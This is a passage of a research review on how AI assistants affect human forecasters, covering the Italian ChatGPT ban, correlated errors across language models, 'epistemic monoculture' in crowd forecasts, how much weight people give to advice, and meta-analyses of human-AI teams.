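A month-long ban on ChatGPT in Italy provides evidence about professionals. The country's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT had broken privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy between 31 March and 28 April 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the ban came as a surprise and had nothing to do with ChatGPT's economic effects. The paper locates financial analysts by the country codes of their office telephone numbers, then compares those in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. News about a firm would affect both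 groups, so it could not easily explain a difference between them.

During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also find that the ban made forecasts less accurate. They checked analysts' reports for AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy had used AI less. The harm was greater among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted and among those with a technical background. This pattern makes the loss of ChatGPT a more convincing explanation than some unrelated event in Italy that April.

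The ban shows the effect of taking a tool away, which may differ from the effect of providing it. Analysts who had built ChatGPT into their routine may have forecast worse without it than if they had never used it, in which case the study overstates the benefit. But some analysts could have evaded the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and this would make the measured effect too small. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that many did, because a VPN can slow the connection and some companies forbid it.

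The analysts probably also used ChatGPT differently from the participants in the experiment. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that it helped people find and analyse financial information, which differs from suggesting a number. The ban made analysts rely more on industry-wide information. Analysts who draw on the same industry news may well make similar errors, so ChatGPT might have made their errors less correlated by helping them with firm-specific details. Confirming this would require comparing their errors directly.

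### Machine forecasts before chatbots

Before language models were good enough to advise human forecasters, researchers tested whether machines could help them. IARPA, which had funded the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won, later ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined people with statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's entry, SAGE, which forecast 398 questions between April and November 2019. The team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of the system. One showed only historical data and news, while the other two also showed forecasts from statistical models that project past figures forward. These extras were available for 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people, who saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

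SAGE's best crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the control group's best (on the 0-to-2 version of the score). This 10% improvement overstates how much the machines helped, because SAGE's winning method pooled the control group's forecasts with those of its own users and so drew on many more people. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a better pooling formula alone would have produced about 31% of the advantage, and that adding SAGE's human forecasters brings the total to about 97%. Adding the machine forecasts directly to the pool contributed only the last few per cent.

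However, some of SAGE's human forecasters had already seen the machine forecasts. On questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, crowds that could see model forecasts scored 6% better than crowds that could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among individuals, only the more skilled became more accurate than the control group. The average person who saw the model forecasts did slightly worse than the average person in the control group, which used a different platform.

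In this case, showing many people the same machine forecast did not visibly harm the crowd's forecast. One likely reason is that the models and the people did poorly on different questions. The correlation between the scores of one of the best models and the best human crowd forecast was only 0.3. A formula that extrapolates from past data adds something that people reading the news may lack, but a language model that draws on the same news as its users may add less.

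### Trials with newer models

No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared individuals forecasting real events with a current chat assistant against individuals with no AI. Xu and colleagues surveyed the field in August 2026, and their evidence on how AI help affects human forecasters still came mainly from the 2023 experiment and a pilot study. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants revise their forecasts after advice from AI or a human expert. They play the manager of an imaginary city, so the experiment can show how people use advice but not whether they become better at forecasting real events.

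The pilot in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a closer test. Teams of three forecast events on Polymarket, and each member gave their own probability. Some teams had no AI, and others used one of four language models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Members of the human-only teams had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the 42 people who used AI, pooled across models, averaged about 0.136, an improvement of roughly 8%. This is far less than in the 2023 experiment, as one might expect on yes/no questions if the earlier gain came mostly from preventing wild guesses. But the pilot is too small to settle the matter. Scores varied so widely among the AI users that replacing a few of them could have reversed the result, and Ming does not say that the teams were assigned at random.

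*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, November 2026) is a randomised trial that compares forecasts made with and without AI, but it tests teams. Groups of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 professional games in short online chats. In half the chats, an AI agent followed the conversation, searched the internet for facts the group seemed to lack and posted them unprompted. The researchers switched the agent on and off between questions, so each group worked both with and without it.

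When the groups forecast which team would win and by how much, the agent reduced their average error by 25%, and the share of correctly chosen winners rose from 60.0% to 76.4%. When they forecast the total number of runs, the agent made no detectable difference. Schumann and colleagues point out that the fans were much worse at forecasting runs, so their answers may have been close to random. Another possible explanation is that the questions about runs already included the bookmakers' expected total, which is probably the most useful single fact anyone could have found. The questions about winners included no odds, so an agent with free access to the internet could have supplied them or the opinions of experts.

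Other researchers need to repeat the result. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which has an interest in such agents, and the benefit for winners was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073) when all the games were analysed together. The trial does show how an assistant might improve a group's forecast without giving everyone the same number. In one chat, a group strongly favoured the Boston Red Sox until the agent mentioned that the opposing pitcher had been playing well. The group then forecast a narrower Boston win, by one or two runs, and Boston won by two.

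## The view that AI assistants make forecasters alike

An AI agent that posts a fact in one group's chat can mislead only that group. An assistant that thousands of people consult before forecasting could mislead them all at once. The argument that this will damage crowd forecasts has four premises:

1. Many forecasters consult a few AI models.
2. Those models make the same mistakes.
3. Forecasters who consult the models adopt their mistakes.
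4. Pooling the forecasts does not remove the mistakes.

Spiro calls the feared outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant one crop variety and can lose everything to one disease. There is fairly good evidence that different models make the same mistakes, but much less that forecasters have adopted those mistakes.

### When people see each other's estimates

Researchers studied how influence affects crowds well before chatbots existed. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either the group's average estimate or everyone's estimates, except on the control questions, where they saw neither.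 They earned money for accurate estimates and gained nothing by conforming.

When the students saw other people's estimates, the spread fell sharply but the crowd's error barely changed. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that influence undermined the wisdom of the crowd. However, crowd error equals average individual error minus spread, including on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, so the students must have become more accurate on average as their estimates became more alike.

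Once the students' estimates had converged, the truth tended to lie towards the edge of their range. The students felt more confident, although the group was no more accurate. Anyone who took close agreement as a sign of reliability, such as a government, would have trusted the estimates too much.

Social influence can also make a crowd more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly placed people in a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. In the decentralised networks everyone had equal influence, while in the centralised ones one person communicated with everybody. The groups estimated quantities such as the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Influence made the group estimates more accurate in decentralised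 networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

A widely used assistant resembles the person at the centre of Becker and colleagues' network, but they chose that person at random, whereas people consult an assistant because they expect it to know more than they do. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. For example, if most people guess far too low, a central person with an unusually high guess may pull the group towards the truth. In the mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), influence likewise helps or harms depending on how diverse and accurate the crowd was to begin with.

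### Individual gains and collective losses

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled the worry about shared algorithms mathematically, using firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgment. The algorithm may be the better choice for each firm, yet the firms together can end up with worse employees than if each had used its own judgment, because the algorithm makes the same mistakes for all of them.

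Forecasters have similar incentives. Someone who wants the best personal score should use the most accurate assistant, even if everyone else uses it too. Any harm from the loss of variety falls on the people who rely on the crowd forecast. But the theorem shows only that such harm is possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the harm can be in a related model of hiring with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

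Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found the same conflict between individual and collective benefit in an experiment on short stories. Evaluators rated stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable when the writers had received ideas from a language model, and the less creative writers improved the most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without help.

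Other experiments have mostly agreed. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of creative work and found that AI made people's output slightly more similar. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a specific problem. The effect may also persist when people later work without AI, although few studies have tested this.

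These studies of short stories cannot show that AI makes crowd forecasts worse. When stories become more alike, readers lose variety, but forecasts should become more alike as forecasters learn more. The crowd forecast suffers only if the forecasters' errors become correlated, and studies of stories cannot measure that because a story has no right answer.

### How many people consult how few models

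The best figures on how many forecasters use AI come from finance. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors, who trade with their own money, said they used generative AI for investment decisions. ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 leading AI tools in April 2025.

Professionals may be more cautious about using AI. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, cite a survey in which 58% of analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research. They also found that the share of US analysts' reports citing the data provider FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after FactSet added an AI system in December 2023, though analysts who cite FactSet have not necessarily used its AI.

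People who consult the same model may not get the same answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.60 when they all had the same instructions, and 0.44 when each had a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert. The market was no less accurate with different roles. Forecasters who prompt an assistant in their own ways may therefore share fewer of its mistakes than those who all ask for a number.

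### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Spiro asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question and some background, and replied with a probability and no reasoning. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. On 27% of the questions, all three models were nearly certain and right, which suggests they had learned the outcomes in training. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

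Spiro concludes that the models are "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at 1.3, although the standard formula gives about 1.2. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. Correlation does not measure this kind of shared bias, so in that respect the models' correlation of 0.77 understates what they have in common.

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared models with people on the same task. Both judged whether news headlines were genuine or altered, for example by swapping "men" and "women". To measure similarity, Abels and Lenaerts counted how often two judges were both right (a), both wrong (d), or right when the other was wrong (b and c), and calculated the Q-statistic:

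Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

Two judges' mistakes can be compared on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.855 among 18 models, 0.387 among 40 people and 0.548 in groups that mixed models and people.

An example with 100 headlines shows the size of this difference. Two judges who each make 40 mistakes would share about 16 of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they share 30, Q is 0.875, close to the figure for models. Two judges who each make 45 unrelated mistakes would share about 20. If they share 25, Q is 0.37, close to the figure for people.

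But people were right only 55% of the time, so much of the variety in their answers probably came from guessing. The models averaged 61%. Averaging the judgments of eight people raised their accuracy to 61.1%, and averaging eight models raised theirs by less, to 65.2%. The study shows that models make similar mistakes, but it doesn't show that people pick up those mistakes, because nobody in it consulted a model before answering.

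Spiro offers three possible reasons why models from different companies fail together. They learn from much of the same text, they have similar designs, and their developers train them further on human ratings of their answers. Begin and colleagues tested a form of this last step, called preference optimisation, by comparing models before and after it. In one model with 70 billion parameters, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

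This result helps explain why two users of one assistant would get the same mistakes, but not why assistants from different companies would agree, because the comparison was between copies of one model. Across four families of small models, the error correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. Both figures may be higher than they would be for forecasts, because the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which the models may all have learned from the same websites.

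Accuracy and similarity may well increase together. According to Begin and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that errors were more correlated among the more capable ones. However, accurate models need not make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

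### How much of the correlation comes from the questions

The main objection to Spiro's figure of 0.77 is that a shared yes/no outcome makes errors correlated even when forecasters have nothing in common, as with the two people who always answer 0.5. Even if their answers vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the events happen, their errors still have a correlation of 0.96.

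The same problem arises with forecasters who do know something. Suppose two people have separate sources, each correct 80% of the time, and they forecast probabilities of 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. Half the events happen, as before. Each person's Brier score is 0.16, about the same as that of the best model in Spiro's study, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64. If they overconfidently forecast 0.95 or 0.05 from the same evidence, each Brier score is 0.18, about the same as those of the other two models, but the correlation is only 0.29.

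The models' 0.77 is higher than either figure, which suggests that the models share some mistakes. But the part due to the outcomes alone depends on how confident the forecasters are and how many events happen, so subtracting a fixed amount from 0.77 wouldn't give the models' real similarity.

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 between models' errors with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. By the same measure, the errors of two people with separate sources and well-judged confidence would be correlated far above that range. The claim that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is therefore unreliable.

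Differences in question difficulty can also make models seem more alike than they are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that independent models tend to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. They reanalysed two sets of exam results, one for 72 models and the other for 451, and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed slightly less alike than chance would predict.

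That does not prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed alike, since any question they all missed counted as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. The models may therefore be fairly independent, or so alike that the method cannot detect it.

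For a crowd forecast, why the models fail together matters less than whether people would have failed on the same questions without them. If they would have, consulting the models reduces the crowd's variety only a little. Researchers could find out by calculating the error correlations between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions. The headline study comes closest to such a comparison. In that study the models were much more alike than the people, but both were judging headlines rather than forecasting.

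### Did Metaculus forecasters follow the models?

Spiro compared forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after ChatGPT's launch and found little sign that forecasters had adopted the models' mistakes. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way from its earlier forecast to the models' answer (coefficient 0.023, p = 0.36).

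The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd may have ignored the models or moved up to 7% of the way towards them. The crowd moved about 6% of the way towards the truth over the same period, so the test cannot rule out that the models had as much influence as the facts. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, but the study's figures imply a number closer to 1,300, because quadrupling the number of questions only halves the uncertainty.

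Spiro found no change in the variance of the crowd forecasts either, but this does not show that individual forecasters still disagreed as much as before. The test measured how much the crowd forecasts differed from question to question, which could have stayed the same even if people had come to agree completely on every question.

The study's timing and participants also made an effect hard to find. Spiro took the first crowd forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. The three models used in place of ChatGPT came out much later and may have given different answers from those forecasters saw. Metaculus users were unlikely to defer to AI, since their crowd forecast had about half the Brier score of the best model (lower is better). The result is weak evidence about less skilled people using better assistants in 2026.

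In another test, Spiro compared the average errors of the models and the crowd by topic. Positive numbers mean that forecasts were too high.

| Topic | Models | Crowd, questions resolved before ChatGPT | Crowd, questions resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
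| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

The correlation between the crowd's pattern of errors and the models' was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. If forecasters had been copying the models, it should have risen. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training text, and that Metaculus users may later have corrected for AI's overconfidence about technology.

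Five topics are too few to support much of this. Without technology, which had only 16 questions before the launch, the earlier correlation would be 0.55. The later figures for health and technology are based on six and eight questions, so chance could easily move them by 0.1. The change in correlation was not significant in Spiro's own test (p = 0.92).

Shared outcomes are a problem here too. About three-quarters of the questions resolved before the launch, so if the models' averages cover both periods, they depend mostly on the same outcomes as the crowd's earlier averages. If unusually few of those events happened, both sets of averages would have been too high, and so more alike, without any effect on the crowd's later averages.

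If Spiro is right that models inherited human biases, assistants may do less new damage than the monoculture argument implies. On technology, the crowd was already as far off as the models, so following the models would not have changed its average error. On health, the crowd had almost no bias, and following the models would have introduced one. Spiro worries that people will be slower to abandon their own bias if they hear it from a source that seems objective. Measuring this would require following the same forecasters over time.

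### Investors and analysts

In the stock market, He found stronger signs of AI influence by studying 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, He compared trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by retail investors fell about 6% during outages, so some of them had evidently been using ChatGPT.

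Stocks also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns across the market explained 11% of their variation during outages, compared with 17% at other times. Unusual trading volume suggested that investors also disagreed more about individual stocks. He concludes that ChatGPT had been making investors' beliefs more alike.

Beliefs can become more alike because people learn the same truth, so He checked whether price moves later reversed. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall with heavy retail selling for a few minutes and then recover over the following days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted together. Prices did not reverse after heavy buying, so the buyers may have acted on sound information.

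The outages were unexpected, which makes ChatGPT a credible cause of the differences. But He could not see what individual investors asked or traded, and trading volume measures disagreement only indirectly. Stocks may also have moved together less simply because retail investors traded less. Even if He is right about beliefs, decisions people make within minutes may depend more on one tool than forecasts they research for days.

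The evidence about professional analysts is less direct. Xue and colleagues compared reports that cited FactSet with other reports, before and after FactSet added its AI. The FactSet reports came to use 26% more distinct sources and cover 24% more topics, but their forecasts became relatively less accurate, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads. Using more sources does not necessarily make reports more different from one another, since the AI may point every analyst to the same additional sources.

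Xue and colleagues did not measure whether analysts' forecasts for the same firm moved closer together, which matters because variety seems to help analysts as a group. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren sorted analysts' revisions by how they used public information into five types, including herding, contrarian and independent ones. When the forecasts for a firm included more types, they were further apart and their consensus was more accurate. This finding fits the monoculture argument better than Reia and Fontanari's study of economists' forecasts, in which wider disagreement went with larger crowd errors. Variety in how people use evidence may be a better sign of an accurate crowd than disagreement alone.

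Crowd forecasts of large companies' earnings have not become visibly worse since ChatGPT appeared. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) compares analysts' consensus forecasts of earnings per share with the results for large US companies in the S&P 500. The average error was 0.25% of the share price in 2015–2019 and 0.22% in 2023–2025. This is weak evidence about AI, because the paper has no data on which analysts used AI and covers only companies that were in the index at the end of 2025. The comparison also could not reveal a small harm from AI if other improvements offset it.

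Evidence about real prediction markets is scarcer. Begin and colleagues found that simulated markets of 5 to 40 copies of one model were no more accurate than a single copy, which answered 70% of the questions correctly. But people who trade on Polymarket after consulting an assistant also bring their own information, and they can profit by betting against a mistake that others share.

### How far people can follow a less accurate assistant

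Pooling does not remove an error that everyone has adopted, but a crowd can still gain from partly following an assistant that is less accurate than the crowd itself. Suppose every forecaster moves the same share, w, of the way from their own forecast to the assistant's answer. The mean and median forecasts then move by the same share. If C is the crowd's original Brier score, A the assistant's, and r the correlation between their errors, the crowd's new score is:

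(1 − w)²C + w²A + 2w(1 − w)r√(CA)

This ignores any average bias towards "yes" or "no". The table uses the scores from Spiro's study for the Metaculus crowd (0.084) and the best model (0.161). The correlations are invented. If half the events happen, a well-calibrated crowd and assistant with separate evidence would have a correlation of roughly 0.5, while a correlation of 0.8 would mean that they shared many mistakes.

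| How far everyone moves towards the assistant | Crowd's Brier score if r = 0.5 | Crowd's Brier score if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 20% of the way | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 50% of the way | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| All the way | 0.161 | 0.161 |

If the assistant's evidence is separate from the crowd's, the crowd forecast improves when people move less than about 40% of the way toward the assistant's forecast, even though the assistant's Brier score is nearly twice as high, and therefore worse. Any movement toward the assistant makes the crowd forecast less accurate if the two make mostly the same mistakes. Forecasters who adopt some of an assistant's errors may therefore still improve the crowd forecast, if they keep enough of their own judgment and the assistant contributes something they lacked.

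The danger decreases as assistants improve. If the assistant is as accurate as the crowd, the formula shows that forecasters cannot worsen the crowd's average score by moving towards the assistant's forecast, however far they move. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans on ordinary questions, so the monoculture argument is strongest for weaker assistants and for topics on which AI still lags behind a good crowd.

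This calculation assumes that people research a question as thoroughly as they would without an assistant. If they do less research because they can easily get an answer, their own forecasts will get worse and will draw on less information that the assistant doesn't have. The crowd could then become less accurate even if nobody moved far towards the assistant's answer.

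## The view that the effect depends on the forecaster

Supporters of a third view argue that AI help makes some forecasters more accurate and others less accurate, so the average effect may apply to hardly anyone. Some people ignore the advice, some copy it, and others use it to find out what they missed. The calculation of how far a crowd can follow a weaker assistant left out these differences, because it assumed that everyone moves the same share of the way towards the assistant's answer. Most of the evidence they cite is about individual accuracy rather than crowd accuracy.

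### How much weight to give advice

Psychologists measure how far people follow advice by asking for a forecast before and after they see it:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast)/(advice − first forecast)

Suppose Ben first gives a rate cut a probability of 0.30, the assistant gives 0.70, and Ben settles on 0.42. He has moved 0.12 of the 0.40 between his first forecast and the assistant's, so his weight of advice is 30%. The weight is 0% for someone who ignores the advice and 100% for someone who copies it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this measure, unlike a count of how often people switch answers, also works when they adjust a number.

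The weight shows how far Ben moved, but not whether he should have. The formula for a crowd that moves towards an assistant also holds for one person. If S is the person's average squared error, A the assistant's, and r the correlation between their errors, and neither is biased, the weight that gives the lowest average error is:

best weight = (S − r√(SA))/(S + A − 2r√(SA))

| Assistant's average squared error | Best weight if r = 0 | Best weight if r = 0.5 |
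|---|---|---|
| Twice the person's | 33% | 18% |
| Same as the person's | 50% | 50% |
| Half the person's | 67% | 82% |
| A quarter of the person's | 80% | 100% |

If Ben's errors and the assistant's are unrelated, giving the assistant 30% weight is right only when its squared error is about 2.3 times his own. He is giving too little weight to a better assistant and too much to a much worse one. When the more accurate source makes many of the same errors as the person, it should get even more weight, because the person's own forecast then adds less. On yes/no questions, everyone's errors are correlated because they are measured against the same outcome, so the right-hand column is usually more realistic.

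These are the best fixed weights, but a skilled user would do better by varying the weight, following the assistant where it has better evidence and resisting it elsewhere. Two people could follow an assistant equally often but differ widely in how well they choose when to follow it. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore counts four outcomes separately: following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding correct advice and overriding wrong advice.

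People usually give other people's advice too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that the best weight for the advice of one randomly chosen person is generally 50%, but people typically give it 30–35%. In one of the paper's experiments, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 45%, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The estimate was really the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to copy it.

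People also varied widely around that average of 45%. The standard deviation of the weights in the algorithm group was 37 percentage points, whereas weights spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of 29. Many people must therefore have either largely ignored the estimate or largely adopted it.

In another of their experiments, Logg and colleagues found that professionals who forecast regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both drew on some of the same information.

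### A pilot with three kinds of user

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Ming's pilot, which used questions from Polymarket. People using AI did about 8% better on average than people without it. Ming recruited adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and analysed results from 77 of them. Each team forecast 10 questions drawn at random from a pool of 30 on economics, international relations and business. Participants also took reasoning tests and completed questionnaires on traits such as curiosity, intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) and perspective-taking (considering how things look to others).

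Afterwards, Ming sorted the 42 AI users into three groups by how they had worked. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it, typically considering what might make the forecast wrong while the model handled the data.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average Brier score |
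|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |

The modest average gain thus combines improvements for 33 people with a large loss for nine. The Validators scored worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 0.5 every time, although the confidence interval for this small group (0.206 to 0.427) includes 0.25.

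Ming's summary overstates how well the other two groups did. Ming says the Automators matched the model, but their Brier score was nearly twice the models' average and worse than the weakest model's score of 0.071. They must have changed some of the answers or received different ones from those Ming recorded. Ming says the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but on average they came very close to it without beating it.

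Reasoning ability hardly predicted accuracy among the AI users (correlations with error of about −0.1). People who scored higher on perspective-taking tended to make smaller errors (−0.32), and the Cyborgs scored far above the other AI users on humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. But all these traits were also associated with smaller errors among people without AI, so they may indicate general forecasting skill rather than skill at using AI.

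The pilot also cannot show that reasoning like a Cyborg made anyone more accurate. Ming did not assign people to a style, and those who chose to question the model may have already known more. People also worked in teams of three on shared questions, so nine Cyborgs provide less independent evidence than nine people working separately.

The data also show signs of a problem. The confidence interval for the people without AI, 0.144 to 0.150, implies that their individual averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Over ten questions, luck alone should produce a much larger one, about 0.08 for forecasters who give 0.8 to the more likely answer and are right 80% of the time. Ming lists the low variation as a limitation but does not explain it. One excluded participant had a recorded score of −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squared numbers.

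Ming calls the results preliminary and is preparing a larger trial with a plan registered in advance. Xu and colleagues also call the pilot preliminary, and recommend testing different ways of working with AI rather than assuming that one suits everybody.

More than half of the AI users in the pilot were Automators. If they had all copied the same assistant's forecast exactly, that forecast would have been the median among AI users. The pilot did not measure crowd accuracy.

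### When more information makes analysts less accurate

Ming's groups differed in how they reasoned, but how well one person uses AI may also vary with their workload. Analysts' reports citing FactSet drew on more sources but became less accurate after the company added Mercury, an AI system that lets analysts search financial databases by asking questions in ordinary language. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to workload. Their study covers 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages between January 2022 and October 2024.

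To measure accuracy, Xue and colleagues compared each analyst's error with the median error of everyone who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days. After Mercury's launch, reports citing FactSet became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other reports. They were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. The table shows the change in accuracy by workload.

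| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of team (small teams have the heavier workload) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Companies with revised forecasts that day (two or more, or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

None of the changes under lighter workloads was statistically significant, but the evidence that the changes differed between heavy and light workloads is fairly weak. Only the difference for companies followed passed the usual 5% threshold, and that was in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

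Xue and colleagues argue that the AI gave analysts more information than they had time to check and reconcile. Reports citing FactSet came to contain more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more conflicting signals were less accurate. To test whether the information itself had become worse, they trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from signals in the reports, company accounts and recent forecasts by other analysts. After Mercury's launch, the analysts' forecasts in the FactSet reports became less accurate, but the model's forecasts for the same reports did not.

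This comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it. The model had access to the average of other analysts' forecasts, and if its own forecasts depended mainly on that average, poorer signals in the reports would hardly have affected them. However, a separate test found that the signals in the FactSet reports predicted later earnings about as well after the launch as before, so the extra information does not seem to have been misleading.

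Accuracy is measured against other analysts, so those citing FactSet may also have fallen behind partly because other AI tools helped their rivals more. When Italy banned ChatGPT, analysts who lost access became less accurate. Xue and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because analysts probably used ChatGPT mostly to save time on routine work, whereas Mercury gave them more to read.

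### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Most of these experiments predate chat assistants, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision.

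The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which similar participants used the same interface to identify birds and to spot fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People were right about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers.

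Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the view has some support, but the person's skill at the particular task matters rather than a general talent for using AI. The people who did well at the bird task in this experiment were the same sort of people who could barely recognise a fake review.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AutoAnalysis*, an update for generative AI that used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. That last comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. People gained more from AI help where the AI was stronger than they were, and online workers paid for small tasks gained less than other participants. The researchers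 checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Both analyses found that more than 90% of the variation between results was due to something other than chance. This is strong evidence that the average combines effects that differ. But the variation is between experiments, which differ in tasks, tools and measures as well as participants, so it does not show that people differ in any lasting way.

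### Does AI help weaken unaided skill?

Relying on AI may also make forecasters less accurate on their own if they stop practising. They would then do best to give the assistant's forecasts more weight, which would leave them even less reason to practise.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

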